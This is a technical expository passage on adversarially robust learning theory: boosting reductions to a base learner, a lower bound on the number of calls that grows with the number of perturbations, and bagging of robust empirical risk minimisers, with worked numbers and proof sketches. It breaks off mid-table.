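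Better ordinary compression schemes do not directly reduce the sample size. Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme keeps about d·d* examples, which can be exponential in d. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues published a proof, found by a system of AI agents, that every class of finite VC dimension has a scheme that keeps about d² log² d examples, regardless of d*. They do not bound the time it takes to find the compressed set. Their scheme also uses some of the kept points to specify which hypotheses vote. On an inflated dataset those points would be perturbations, so applying the scheme directly would make the bound depend on |U| again.

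### What the outer loop is worth

Running ZeroRobustLoss once on the whole training set would also produce a vote that is correct on every perturbation of every example, and it would take only about 112 ln(m|U|) rounds instead of the product of two such round counts. The outer loop is only there to make the sample size independent of |U|.

The votes that ZeroRobustLoss can return have a VC dimension of order d·d*·log d*. By the earlier bound, their robust loss class has a dimension of at most that number times log |U|. A single loop therefore learns robustly from about d·d*·log |U| / ε examples, up to other logarithmic factors. The two-loop reduction needs about d·d*² / ε, so the single loop needs fewer examples when log |U| is smaller than d*.

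With a thousand perturbations, log₂ |U| is about 10. If d* is 10 or more, the outer loop multiplies the number of calls by more than a thousand without improving the bound on the sample size. For the small colour image, log₂ |U| is more than 12,500. If d* is 10, the two-loop bound is smaller by a factor of several hundred or more, depending on how one counts the logarithms of d*. Neither version works for infinite perturbation sets, so the outer loop helps only when the set is finite but extremely large.

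### How many calls this means

The boosting guarantee has an explicit constant, 112, so we can calculate the number of rounds for particular values. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples with 1,000 perturbations each, and every set L has 100 examples.

| | Points in the inflated dataset | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One run of ZeroRobustLoss | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 1,290 |
| Outer loop | 10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000 | 1,806 |

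Each of the 1,806 outer rounds runs ZeroRobustLoss once, and each run takes 1,290 rounds with at least one call to A, for a total of at least 2.3 million calls. Each call succeeds with probability at least 2/3, so a round may need 1.5 calls on average. That raises the total to about 3.5 million if the outer loop never redraws a sample.

Boosting has to make almost all of these calls one after another. If a call takes one second, 3.5 million of them take 40 days. If it takes an hour, as training a neural network easily can, they take about 400 years.

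The total grows slowly with the number of perturbations. Going from a thousand perturbations to a million multiplies the total by 2.3, to 5.3 million rounds. In the earlier reduction by Attias and colleagues, the same change multiplies the number of ERM calls by about 4,000. But for the small colour image, ln |U| is about 8,700, so each loop takes almost a million rounds and the total is about 950 billion.

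The values in the table are also too small for the theorem to guarantee anything. Even if the final vote had only 324 members, which is the factor that comes from the margin of 1/18, it would depend on up to 32,400 training examples, more than three times as many as there are. The compression bound would need about five million examples to guarantee a robust risk of 10%, so the constants are a problem for the sample size as well as the running time. The larger sample would hardly affect the number of calls, since the outer loop would take about 2,500 rounds instead of 1,806.

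All of these figures come from worst-case guarantees. On the line, a simple procedure that looked for mistakes and corrected them found a robust threshold after three calls, whereas α-Boost schedules 201 rounds on the same six points. An implementation could stop as soon as the vote is right everywhere, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will happen early.

### What the reviewers objected to

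The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper by Montasser and colleagues in 2020 and published the reviews and the response to them. The four reviewers found the question important, and the area chair, who summarized their opinions, called the result novel. Most of the reviewers' doubts concerned its practical relevance.

One reviewer objected that the paper contained only theory and that its connection to experimental work on robustness was unclear. Inflating the dataset is impractical for the continuous perturbation sets used in most experiments. Montasser and colleagues replied that a formal treatment helps to identify what kind of access to the perturbations a learning method needs. This is a fair reason to study the question, but it does not make the algorithm usable. They acknowledge in the paper that time and memory grow in proportion to |U|, and they describe other forms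 of access that avoid listing every perturbation.

The theorem also assumes that A reaches an error of 1/3 on every realizable distribution over perturbed points. Nobody has proved this for the usual ways of training neural networks, and boosting deliberately gives A distributions that concentrate on the points earlier hypotheses got wrong.

Another reviewer wrote that the result was far from "computationally relevant", but added that this was a hard problem and not the fault of the paper. The same reviewer saw the main contribution as conceptual, because the 2019 paper had already shown that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. The reduction does not make any new classes robustly learnable, but it shows that RERM is unnecessary and that the number of calls can be small compared with |U|.

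The dependence on log |U| is easier to defend. Specifying one perturbation takes log |U| bits, and Montasser points out in his thesis that the running times of many standard optimisation methods depend on the number of bits in a similar way. A number of calls polynomial in log |U| is therefore reasonable by the usual standards of complexity theory, even when |U| is extremely large.

A reviewer also noted that d* can be exponential in d and concluded that the number of calls could be too. The response conceded this but pointed out that d* is polynomial in d for many natural classes, including neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1. This follows from the bound on the dual dimension of votes. The published theorem's bound on the number of calls is better than this exchange suggests, because d* appears only inside log m, which grows at most linearly in d even when d* is exponential. The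 sample size can still be exponential in d, because it contains d* squared.

The same reviewer criticised the restriction to the realizable setting, because real data rarely allow a hypothesis with zero robust risk. According to the response, the results extend to Massart noise, where each label is wrong with probability below a fixed limit under 1/2, with roughly the same complexity. The published paper does not include this extension. It mentions a known way to get from the realizable to the agnostic setting, but that method takes time exponential in d.

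The remaining objection was the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for some base learners, every reduction needs at least on the order of log |U| calls, whereas their reduction makes on the order of log² |U|. For images, log |U| is proportional to the number of pixels, so the lower bound grows linearly with the number of pixels and the upper bound quadratically. With the 3,072 colour values of the small image, the bounds differ by a factor in the thousands. Bagging later replaced the outer loop with far fewer runs, which can be done in parallel.

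## Why the number of calls must grow with the number of perturbations

The general reduction makes on the order of log² |U| calls to the base learner, with one factor of log |U| from each boosting loop. In the same 2020 paper, Montasser and colleagues showed that if a reduction has to work with any base learner, the number of calls it needs must grow with the number of perturbations.

Their theorem has several conditions. Let |U| be any sufficiently large whole number, and suppose that there are at least |U|^(10|U|) possible inputs. Then there is a perturbation map with |U| perturbations per input such that, for every reduction B and every ε > 0, some hypothesis class and some PAC learner A for that class have the following property. If B receives at most |U|⁹/8 training examples, then to learn robustly it must make at least

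T ≥ log |U| / log(2/ε)

calls to A. The hypotheses that A can return form a class of VC dimension 1.

The perturbation map is chosen first, so the designer of B can take it into account. The class and the learner are chosen last, so B can find out about them only through its training examples and its calls.

### The easier bound from boosting theory

A similar lower bound for boosting dates from the 1990s. In Yoav Freund's version, as stated in *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (Prairie and Tan, 2026), for any boosting algorithm there is a base learner with accuracy 1/2 + γ that the algorithm must call on the order of log(1/ε)/γ² times to reach error ε. A predictor that is right on all |U| perturbations of an example has an error below 1/|U| on them, and setting ε = 1/|U| turns log(1/ε) into log |U|.

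A simplified version of the argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the base learner answers each call with a new, randomly corrupted copy of the correct labels, wrong at each point with probability 1/4. It draws again if the error on the given dataset is above 1/3. After T calls, a given point is wrong in every answer with probability about 4^(−T). With 2^20 perturbations, about one point is still wrong in every answer after ten calls, and B cannot detect it.

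Montasser and colleagues call this kind of learner "crazy". The class to be learned has VC dimension at most 1, but the learner can output almost any labelling, so the VC dimension of its outputs is proportional to |U|. The guarantee for the general reduction depends on the dimensions of the learner's outputs, so for this learner even the sample size in the guarantee would grow with |U|. The easier bound also covers only the calls needed to remove all robust mistakes on the training set, and does not directly concern the robust risk on new examples.

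*Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) gave some reason to hope that simpler hypotheses would reduce the number of calls. The paper points out that the classical bound, which is proportional to 1/γ², needs hypotheses of unbounded VC dimension. When the dimension is bounded, the paper's algorithm needs a number of calls proportional to 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm combines the hypotheses by more complex rules than a majority vote, and the paper proves that such rules are necessary for this saving.

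But the saving is in γ, which a robustness reduction can treat as a constant because its base learner has an error of at most 1/3. The algorithm of Alon and colleagues still makes on the order of (log n)/γ calls on a dataset of n points. For certain structured classes, Prairie and Tan remove γ from the number of calls, but log(1/ε) remains. These results left open whether a base learner with simple outputs could also remove the logarithm.

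### A pool of shared perturbations

In the 2020 proof, the reduction is given every perturbation set but must be unable to determine the correct labels of the perturbations. The construction starts with a pool of |U|^10 points. For each set of |U| points in the pool, the input space contains two further inputs, x⁺ and x⁻, that both have that set as their perturbation set. Every hypothesis in the proof labels x⁺ as +1 and x⁻ as −1. The distribution D can include at most one of the two, because no predictor could label their shared perturbations correctly for both.

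This explains the enormous input space. Every group of |U| points from the pool is the perturbation set of some input, so the list of perturbation sets gives no hint about which groups matter for D. (The clean inputs do not belong to their own perturbation sets in this construction. Adding them would increase |U| by one and would not help B, since their labels are not hidden.)

With |U| = 100 and ε = 0.2, for example, the pool has 10^20 points. A starting labelling gives +1 to half of the pool and −1 to the other half. The proof divides each half into groups of 100 and matches every positive group with a negative one. It then flips a randomly chosen fraction ε/2 of the labels in each group, here 10 labels, to get the target hypothesis h*.

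In each matched pair of groups, h* now labels 10 points in the positive group −1 and 10 points in the negative group +1. Swapping these points gives two new groups of 100, one labeled entirely +1 and the other entirely −1. The first is the perturbation set of some example x⁺, and the second is that of some example x⁻. D is uniform over the 10^18 examples obtained this way from all the matched pairs, and h* has zero robust risk on it.

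A training example reveals its label and, through the perturbation map, the labels of all its perturbations. If B had seen every example in D, it could memorise these labels and would need no calls, so the theorem has to limit the size of the training set. The limit of |U|⁹/8 is one eighth of the number of examples in D. The exponent 9 is arbitrary, since a larger pool would allow a larger training set.

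### A chain of hypotheses

The class contains h* and a chain of less accurate hypotheses h_1, …, h_r. The first, h_1, is the starting labelling, which in the example is wrong on 10 points in every group. In each group, h_2 corrects nine of those ten points, chosen at random, and is still wrong on the remaining one.

In general, each hypothesis leaves a fraction ε/2 of the previous one's errors in each group, so |U|(ε/2)^r errors per group remain after r hypotheses. The chain can continue as long as this number is at least 1, so its length r can be as large as log |U| / log(2/ε), rounded down. In the example, r = 2.

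Along the chain, the label of a point changes at most once, from wrong to right. Two points therefore take at most three of the four possible pairs of labels, so the class has VC dimension 1. Its dual VC dimension d* is only 2, because three hypotheses in chain order can never give a point the labels +1, −1, +1, which would require two changes. The lower bound therefore does not require a rich class or a large d*.

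### One step per call

The base learner A has h* and the whole chain built into it. When B submits a dataset, or more generally a distribution over inputs, A returns the first hypothesis in the chain whose error relative to h* on that input is at most ε. If none qualifies, A returns h*. Every answer therefore meets A's accuracy guarantee while revealing as little as that guarantee allows.

Suppose B has one positive training example from the |U| = 100 construction. It first calls A on all 100 perturbations, each labelled +1. The starting labelling h_1 is wrong on 10 of them, an error of 10%, so A returns h_1. B compares h_1 with the labels, finds the 10 mistakes, and calls A on just those points. On these, h_1 has an error of 100%, but h_2 is wrong on only one, so A returns h_2. B then calls A on that one point, and only on this third call does A have to return h*.

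Each dataset contained only mistakes of the previous hypothesis, but B still needed three calls because it must choose a dataset before it sees the next hypothesis. On any dataset, the next hypothesis corrects each remaining error with probability 1 − ε/2, so its expected error is at most ε/2. By Markov's inequality, its error exceeds ε with probability at most 1/2. So with probability at least 1/2, A can return that hypothesis instead of moving further along the chain.

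This holds on the first call only if B does not already have h_1. The published proof fixes the positive and negative halves of the pool, so a designer who anticipated this choice could make B skip h_1. Choosing the halves and groups at random prevents this.

### What the reduction has to guess

Suppose B has made two calls in the example and received h_1 and h_2. Consider a matched pair of groups whose two examples are not in the training set. In the positive group, both hypotheses give +1 to the same 91 points. This label is correct for 90 of them and wrong for one, and B has no information about which one.

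The proof makes the guess easier for B and shows that B still fails. Suppose B is given two points, z and z′, one of which is the remaining error and the other correctly labeled. The two hypotheses agree on these points, but h* labels one +1 and the other −1, both assignments being equally likely. The point labeled +1 is a perturbation of x⁺, and the other is a perturbation of x⁻.

If B's final predictor gives z and z′ the same label, these points cause a robust mistake on exactly one of the two examples. If it gives them different labels, it is right on both points half of the time and wrong on both the other half. Either way, it averages at least one robust mistake per two examples, so its expected robust risk on unseen matched pairs is at least 1/2. A predictor that always answers +1 has a robust risk of exactly 1/2 on these pairs.

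D has |U|⁹/2 matched pairs of examples, and |U|⁹/8 training examples can come from at most a quarter of them. So if h* remains hidden, the expected robust risk over all of D is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Montasser and colleagues state the weaker bound of 1/4, which is enough for the theorem.

This argument treats the choice between z and z′ as 50-50 after all the calls. But A's answers depend on h*, so they can reveal a little about it. For example, if B submits z alone, it learns the correct label of z from the answer. The 2020 proof does not address this leak, but Montasser bounds a similar one in his 2026 proof that some classes require on the order of d* calls to RERM. The leak is negligible here because, with |U| = 2^20 and ε = 0.1, four calls with five possible answers each convey fewer than ten bits, while there are more than 10^53 unseen pairs.

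### The numbers for a million perturbations

Let |U| = 2^20, or about a million, and ε = 0.1. Each hypothesis then leaves 5% of the previous one's errors. The target flips about 52,400 labels in every group, and h_1 is wrong on all of them. About 2,600 errors remain in h_2, 131 in h_3, and six or seven in h_4. Another step would leave less than one error per group, so the chain ends at h_4.

If A moves one step per call, four calls yield h_1 to h_4 and do not reveal h*, so B needs a fifth. The formula gives the same answer, since log |U| / log(2/ε) = 20/4.32 ≈ 4.6, which rounds up to five. Needing five calls is a very weak requirement in practice, whereas the general reduction schedules millions of boosting rounds for about as many perturbations.

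The proof also leaves some doubt about how often B must fail. A moves one step at a time with probability at least 1/2 per call, so the proof guarantees only that h* stays hidden through T calls with probability at least (1/2)^T. This is 1/16 for T = 4, so the claim that B needs five calls holds only if B must succeed with probability above about 15/16. For larger |U|, the guaranteed probability of failure shrinks as T grows. The bound of 1/4 on the robust risk applies only when h* stays hidden, a condition the paper omits when it states the bound.

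A small change to the argument preserves the logarithmic growth, although the theorem's exact constant requires a reduction that succeeds with high probability. Whenever a hypothesis is not accurate enough, the next one is with probability at least 1/2, so each call moves A forward by at most two steps on average. After T calls, A's expected position in the chain is at most 2T. If the chain has at least 4T hypotheses, A has not reached h* with probability at least 1/2, and the expected robust risk is at least about 3/16. A chain can have log |U| / log(2/ε) hypotheses, so a quarter of that many calls is not enough, even for a reduction that only has to succeed most of the time.

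### More accurate learners and larger calls

The theorem uses the same ε for the accuracy of A and the goal of B, but only the accuracy of A affects the length of the chain in the proof. The bound therefore falls as the base learner A becomes more accurate, as these values for |U| = 2^20 show.

| Error of the base learner | log \|U\| / log(2/ε) | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 5 |
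| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.96 | 1 |

The general reduction assumes only that the learner has an error of 1/3, as in the first row. In the last row, the bound is trivial. When every point in the inflated dataset has equal weight, a learner with an error below 1/(m|U|) makes no mistakes on that dataset, so one call is enough to fit every perturbation.

The A in the proof may have an error of up to ε however much data B submits, so it is not a PAC learner in the full sense, which must reach any accuracy if it receives enough examples. The theorem therefore bounds the number of calls at a fixed accuracy. This restriction is reasonable if calls have a limited size, as in the paper's definition of a reduction, which allows m₀ points per call. A learner cannot in general guarantee an error much below 1/m₀ from m₀ points.

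Boosting theory has a similar trade-off between the number of calls and their size. Prairie and Tan also give a one-call booster for uniformly distributed data and suitably structured classes. Each input in that call combines a number of original inputs proportional to 1/ε, so an error below 1/|U| would require combining more than |U| of them.

### Whether an exact ERM would help

Montasser and colleagues introduce their theorem by asking whether B could make fewer calls if the base learner were more constrained, for instance proper or an ERM. They write that such restrictions don't help. This agrees with the construction for proper learners, since A always returns a member of the class. For ERM, whether it agrees depends on the size of the calls.

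The lower bound does not hold for an exact ERM, which in the realizable setting fits the whole inflated dataset in one call. For the class used in the proof, B can take a single training example and submit its |U| perturbations in one call. Every hypothesis in the chain is wrong on at least one of them, so an exact ERM must return h*, which has zero robust risk.

The remark is correct if a call may contain only m₀ points and m₀ is much smaller than |U|. Suppose each hypothesis in the chain keeps a fraction 1/(2m₀) of the previous one's errors. The next hypothesis then makes at most half an error on average on any m₀ points, so with probability at least 1/2 it makes none. An ERM that breaks ties in favour of the earliest hypothesis can return it, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bound becomes log |U| / log(2m₀). For |U| = 2^20 and m₀ = 100, this is 2.6, or three calls.

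The remark is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover calls of any size. Call size matters for bagging, which can avoid the factor of log |U| by using exact ERM on inflated datasets.

### Which problems the bound covers

For finite input spaces, the required number of inputs is a severe condition. With |U| = 2^20, the theorem needs |U|^(10|U|) inputs, a number with about 63 million digits. There are 2^24,576 possible 32 by 32 colour images with 256 levels per colour value, which is enough only for |U| below 300. The theorem therefore does not cover the earlier image adversary with 17^3,072 perturbations. For |U| near 300 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's lower bound is two calls.

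If pixel values vary continuously, there are infinitely many inputs and the condition holds for every |U|. But the theorem only establishes that some perturbation map is hard. In the construction, every group of |U| pool points is a perturbation set, however far apart the points are. Researchers usually study sets made up of the inputs near x, and a reduction might exploit that structure. The lower bound on calls does not show that such sets are hard, although the 2019 result on proper learners did use them.

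The proof depends just as much on B having no information about the class. By the last step, A only has to learn the class {h*}, so B could return h* without any calls if it had a description of that class. Prairie and Tan raise a related objection to Freund's boosting bound, calling its hard class, which also consists of a single random function, "highly artificial". Their objection applies here too. A developer who wants to make a particular kind of neural network robust has a description of the class, and the theorem does not rule out a reduction built for it. The theorem does apply to the generic wrapper that Montasser and colleagues set out to find, which has to work without such a description.

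### Between log |U| and log² |U|

The lower bound and the general reduction's upper bound still differ by a factor of log |U|. Montasser restated both bounds unchanged in his 2023 thesis.

Part of this gap disappears if the sample size may depend on |U|. Without its outer loop, the general reduction needs only on the order of log(m|U|) calls. Its sample size grows only with log |U|, so when |U| is large it is far below the |U|⁹/8 examples that the lower bound allows. For fixed d, d* and ε, the single loop therefore matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. With 10,000 examples and a million perturbations, the single loop takes about 2,600 rounds, while the lower bound is eight calls when the base learner has an error of 1/3.

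The remaining gap is for reductions whose sample size does not depend on |U|. The lower-bound proof is not evidence that these reductions need a second factor of log |U|, because it applies equally to reductions that use far more data.

Work from 2026 narrows this gap by lowering the upper bound. Montasser notes that the earlier reductions all implement RERM, so any method that makes fewer RERM calls also reduces the number of learner calls they need. Replacing the outer loop with bagging leaves only one factor of log |U|, multiplied by a number that depends on d*.

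## Bagging robust empirical risk minimisers

A single RERM call can fail to produce a robust predictor no matter how many training examples it receives. The improper learner from 2019 avoids this by boosting hypotheses from about m^d RERM calls, and it needs on the order of d·d*/ε examples. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging, a much simpler procedure, needs only about d* calls and a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Leo Breiman introduced bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, in 1996. It trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictors.

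### The algorithm and its guarantee

Each voter comes from three steps:

1. Choose a whole number t at random from m/4 to m − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the examples drawn.

The dataset from step 2 is called a bootstrap sample. Because the same example can come up several times, about 37% of the first t examples do not appear in it. The algorithm repeats the three steps N times, where N is of order d* + log(1/δ), and outputs the majority vote of the N hypotheses.

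Montasser's theorem applies to the realizable setting and to every perturbation map, including those with infinitely many perturbations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote has robust risk

R_U = O( (d + log(1/δ)) / m ).

Reaching a robust risk of ε therefore takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, as many as the best ordinary learners need up to a constant factor. No robust learner can improve on this for all perturbation maps, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

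The dual dimension d* no longer affects the number of examples. For the class with d = 10 and d* = 1,024, the 2019 bound was proportional to d·d* = 10,240, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the new one is proportional to 10. For linear predictors, the bound falls from about d²/ε to d/ε.

The saving in computation is even larger. In the earlier example with m = 1,000 and d = d* = 3, bagging replaces about a billion RERM calls with a constant multiple of three, plus only about d*·m further steps. The calls can also run in parallel, because no bootstrap sample depends on the result of an earlier call. Boosting's rounds are sequential, and Amin Karbasi and Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2024 that reducing their number substantially can require exponentially more calls.

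The theorem compares worst cases over all distributions, so robust learning can still need more data than ordinary learning on a particular distribution. This happens on the Gaussian mixtures that Schmidt et al. studied, which are an easy case for an ordinary learner. Their result does not conflict with the new bound, because linear predictors in p dimensions have a VC dimension of p + 1, which already makes the worst-case bound for ordinary learning proportional to p.

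### Why one hypothesis fails and the average succeeds

The class on which every proper learner fails also shows why averaging helps. In the version with 300 inputs, each hypothesis is non-robust on exactly 100 inputs, and D is uniform on 200 of the 300. Each hypothesis outputs −1 only at its private perturbations, where every other hypothesis is right.

A fixed hypothesis h with a robust risk of 1/4 is non-robust on 50 of the 200 inputs in D. RERM can return h only if the training set misses all 50, which has probability (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10^−13, for 100 random examples. RERM still does badly because there are so many hypotheses like h that almost every training set misses all 50 non-robust inputs of at least one of them.

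Suppose we could train on many fresh training sets and let the resulting hypotheses vote. Only h is wrong at a private perturbation of h, so nearly every voter is right there unless training returns h often. Training can return h often only if h is non-robust on very few inputs. For instance, if there are 200 equally likely inputs, 100 random examples miss a given input 61% of the time. A hypothesis that is non-robust only at that input could therefore be returned often, but it would cause mistakes on just one input in 200.

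The difference lies in when the adversary has to choose. Against a single hypothesis, the adversary sees the hypothesis first and then picks the perturbation that it gets wrong. Against a vote over many training sets, a perturbation is only useful if it defeats a large share of the hypotheses at once. Writing h_S for the hypothesis that RERM returns on a training set S, the two quantities are

average over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{h_S(z) ≠ y} ] and

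average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over S (h_S(z) ≠ y) ].

The first is the expected robust risk of one RERM call, which can stay above a constant for every sample size. Montasser proved that the second always shrinks as the sample grows.

### The proof

The first step is to fix any function φ that assigns to each input x a single perturbation φ(x) in U(x), chosen without looking at the training set. The learning problem then becomes an ordinary one, in which h makes a mistake on (x, y) if h(φ(x)) ≠ y. The sets of examples on which hypotheses make such mistakes have VC dimension at most d, since each example involves only one point. The hypothesis that RERM returns makes no such mistakes on its training examples, because it is correct on all their perturbations, so ordinary bounds for hypotheses that fit their data apply.

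The bound Montasser uses comes from work on ordinary learning with three voters. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves that two hypotheses trained on independent samples of size m are both wrong on the same random example with probability at most of order d/m. If p(x, y) is the probability over S that h_S(φ(x)) ≠ y, then two independent hypotheses are both wrong with probability p(x, y)². The average of p² over random examples is therefore at most c·d/m for some constant c. The more familiar bound on the average of p would also work, but it would add a factor of log(m/d) to the result.

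This holds for every φ, so it also holds for the φ that picks the worst perturbation for the average. Define

a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of Pr over S [ h_S(z) ≠ y ].

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a(x, y) ≥ θ for a random example is at most c·d/(θ²m). A vote over many fresh training sets is wrong at some perturbation only if a(x, y) ≥ 1/2, so its robust risk is at most 4c·d/m. The same φ cannot bound the robust risk of a single RERM call, because the worst perturbation for h_S depends on S.

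A learner has only one training set, so the second step replaces fresh training sets with bootstrap samples. The proof leaves out one of the m training examples, (x_i, y_i), trains the vote on bootstrap samples of the others, and tests it on the example left out. If the vote is wrong at some z in U(x_i), then at least half of the bootstrap samples that omit example i lead to a hypothesis that is wrong at z. If we instead draw m − 1 times from all m examples, the sample omits example i with probability at least 1/e, about 37%. So at least 1/(2e), about 18%, of all such samples lead to a hypothesis wrong at z.

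Montasser then applies the bound on a(x, y) to the uniform distribution over the m training examples, with θ = 1/(2e). At most an O(d/m) fraction of the examples can have a perturbation at which 18% of the hypotheses are wrong, so the leave-one-out test fails on at most O(d) of the m examples in any realizable training set. Because the examples are independent draws from D, the one left out is like a new test example, so the expected robust risk of the vote is also O(d/m).

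Markov's inequality would turn the bound on the expected robust risk into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but it would multiply the bound by 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01. The random choice of t in the algorithm replaces this factor with an added log(1/δ) term, by a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali and others introduced in 2023. For each t from m/4 to m − 1, example t + 1 is a fresh test for the vote trained on the first t examples. By the leave-one-out bound, the vote fails this test with probability at most a constant times d/(t + 1). The sum of 1/(t + 1) over this range is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the expected number of failures is at most a constant times d, and the actual number is very unlikely to exceed this by much more than log(1/δ). Dividing by 3m/4, the number of values of t, bounds the average robust risk of these votes.

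The algorithm pools the votes from all values of t, so the proof must also bound the robust risk of the pooled vote. If at most 3/4 of the pooled votes are correct at some perturbation z, then for at least a seventh of the values of t, at most 7/8 of the votes are correct at z. Otherwise the pooled share would exceed 3/4. The probability that a random example has such a perturbation is therefore at most seven times the average, over t, of the probability that it has a perturbation where at most 7/8 of the votes for that t are correct. The leave-one-out argument also bounds this average, with a larger constant.

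The pool is far too large to compute. Even a training set of 10 examples has 10^10 ordered bootstrap samples of size 10. The last step is therefore to sample N hypotheses from the pool and apply the same uniform-convergence argument that the general reduction uses to reduce its number of voters. With N of order d* + log(1/δ), the share of correct votes in the sample is within 1/8 of the share in the pool, simultaneously for every input, so wherever more than 3/4 of the pool is correct, more than 5/8 of the sample is correct.

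This is the only place where d* enters. In the 2019 proof, d* also increased the number of examples needed, because each extra voter made the final predictor depend on more of them. Montasser's proof first bounds the robust risk of the whole pool, then approximates the pool without using more data.

### A shorter proof by counting

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same bound in September 2026 with a variant they call binomial bagging. It builds each dataset by keeping each training example with probability 1/2, and the exact version takes the vote over all 2^m subsets. Their leave-one-out proof uses only Sauer's lemma and some counting.

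Let q be the number of training examples that fail the leave-one-out test, and for each such example i, let z_i be a perturbation at which the vote is wrong. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of those lead to a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all subsets lead to a mistake at z_i, and the number of mistakes on the q chosen points, averaged over all subsets, is at least q/4. Therefore, at least 1/16 of the subsets lead to q/5 or more mistakes.

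By Sauer's lemma, hypotheses in H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of mistakes on the q points when q ≥ d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 mistakes must therefore come from at least a share 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets. But RERM is right at z_i whenever the subset contains example i. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 examples, and a random subset does so with probability at most 2^(−q/5). Hence

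2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

As in the earlier bound on the robust loss class, the left side grows much faster than the right. For d = 1, the inequality fails for every q above 56, and in general q is at most 60d. This limit does not depend on m or the perturbation map.

The explicit constant makes the bound usable at realistic sample sizes. For d = 10, about 6,000 examples are enough to guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 10%. Montasser leaves the constant in his theorem unspecified. With the factor of 62,400 from Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound in his leave-one-out argument, the bound for d = 10 stays above 1 until about 20 million examples. This is a weakness of the proof and not necessarily of the algorithm, since the two resampling methods are so similar.

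But Montasser's algorithm makes fewer calls. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri run a separate vote for each of about 3m/4 initial segments of the training set, and each vote takes on the order of d* + log(m/δ) RERM calls. With 10,000 examples, they run about 7,500 votes. Montasser draws the segment length t at random for each voter, so the whole procedure needs about as many calls as one of these votes.

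The counting argument also shows when a robust learner can be proper, meaning that it always outputs a member of H. The projection number of a class H is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a proper learner can robustly learn a class with projection number k using on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Thresholds have k = 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is the threshold at their median. The class that no proper learner can learn robustly must therefore have an infinite projection number.

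### What the theorem requires of RERM

Both proofs depend on RERM correctly classifying every perturbation of every example it receives. Adversarial training only approximates this, since its limited search for perturbations may miss some mistakes. In practice, it can also lower the robust error on the training data while the robust error on new data rises, which is known as robust overfitting. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging approximate RERMs might reduce robust overfitting, but leave the question open. Evaluating a vote of N networks would also take N times as much computation as evaluating one.

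Montasser states the theorem for a deterministic RERM, which always returns the same hypothesis for the same dataset. Neural network training usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights. The proof still works if these choices do not depend on the data. For each fixed setting of the random choices, the average of p² is at most c·d/m. Averaging p over the settings before squaring cannot increase the result, so the bound still holds and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

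If RERM runs efficiently for a given class and perturbation map, and d* is not too large, then bagging gives an efficient robust learner. Bagging cannot help where RERM is intractable, and RERM must be intractable for the problems of Bubeck et al. that have an efficient ordinary learner but no efficient robust one.

### Three calls are enough without an adversary

The number of RERM calls can still be exponential in d, because d* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. Results on ordinary learning suggested that fewer might be enough. Larsen showed in 2023 that bagging with on the order of log m ERM calls learns optimally in the ordinary setting. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy then proved that three calls are enough. Their learner splits the training set into three equal parts, finds a classifier that fits each part, and takes the majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most 10^7·(d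 + log(1/δ))/m.

Three voters are enough because the vote is wrong at x only if two of them are wrong there, and for any given pair this has probability of order d/m. The argument for this probability fails when there is an adversary, who can search U(x) for a point at which two of the three hypotheses are wrong, so the test point is no longer independent of them. The vote must be right at every perturbation simultaneously, and the number of voters needed depends on d*.

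Montasser proved that this dependence is unavoidable for any learner that uses RERM as a black box. For every d and m, there is a perturbation map and a finite collection of classes, each with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, for which d* − 1 calls to RERM are not enough. If a learner receives m examples and makes at most d* − 1 calls, then for some class in the collection and some realizable distribution, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds even though the learner may call RERM on any datasets and combine the returned hypotheses in any way. For d = 10, a learner needs at least 2,047 calls to avoid this failure.

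### A pair of inputs that the returned hypotheses treat alike

The case d = 1, with d* = 3, illustrates the idea. The class has K hypotheses, f_1 to f_K, and there are two kinds of perturbations, positive points and negative points. All hypotheses output +1 at a positive point and −1 at a negative point, with at most one exception at each point. Each hypothesis is the exception at one positive point and one negative point.

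One of the hypotheses is the target. Each example has a random label and a random set A that contains almost all the hypotheses but never the target. The perturbations of a positive example are the positive points whose exception, if any, is in A. Negative examples work the same way with negative points. The target classifies all of these perturbations correctly, while each hypothesis in A misclassifies one of them.

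Suppose the learner has made two calls and received f_1 and f_2, neither of which is the target. Consider the positive point with exception f_1 and the negative point with exception f_2.

| Hypothesis | Positive point with exception f_1 | Negative point with exception f_2 |
|---|---|---|
| f_1 | −1 | −1 |
| f_2 | +1 | +1 |
| Every other hypothesis, including the target | +1 | −1 |

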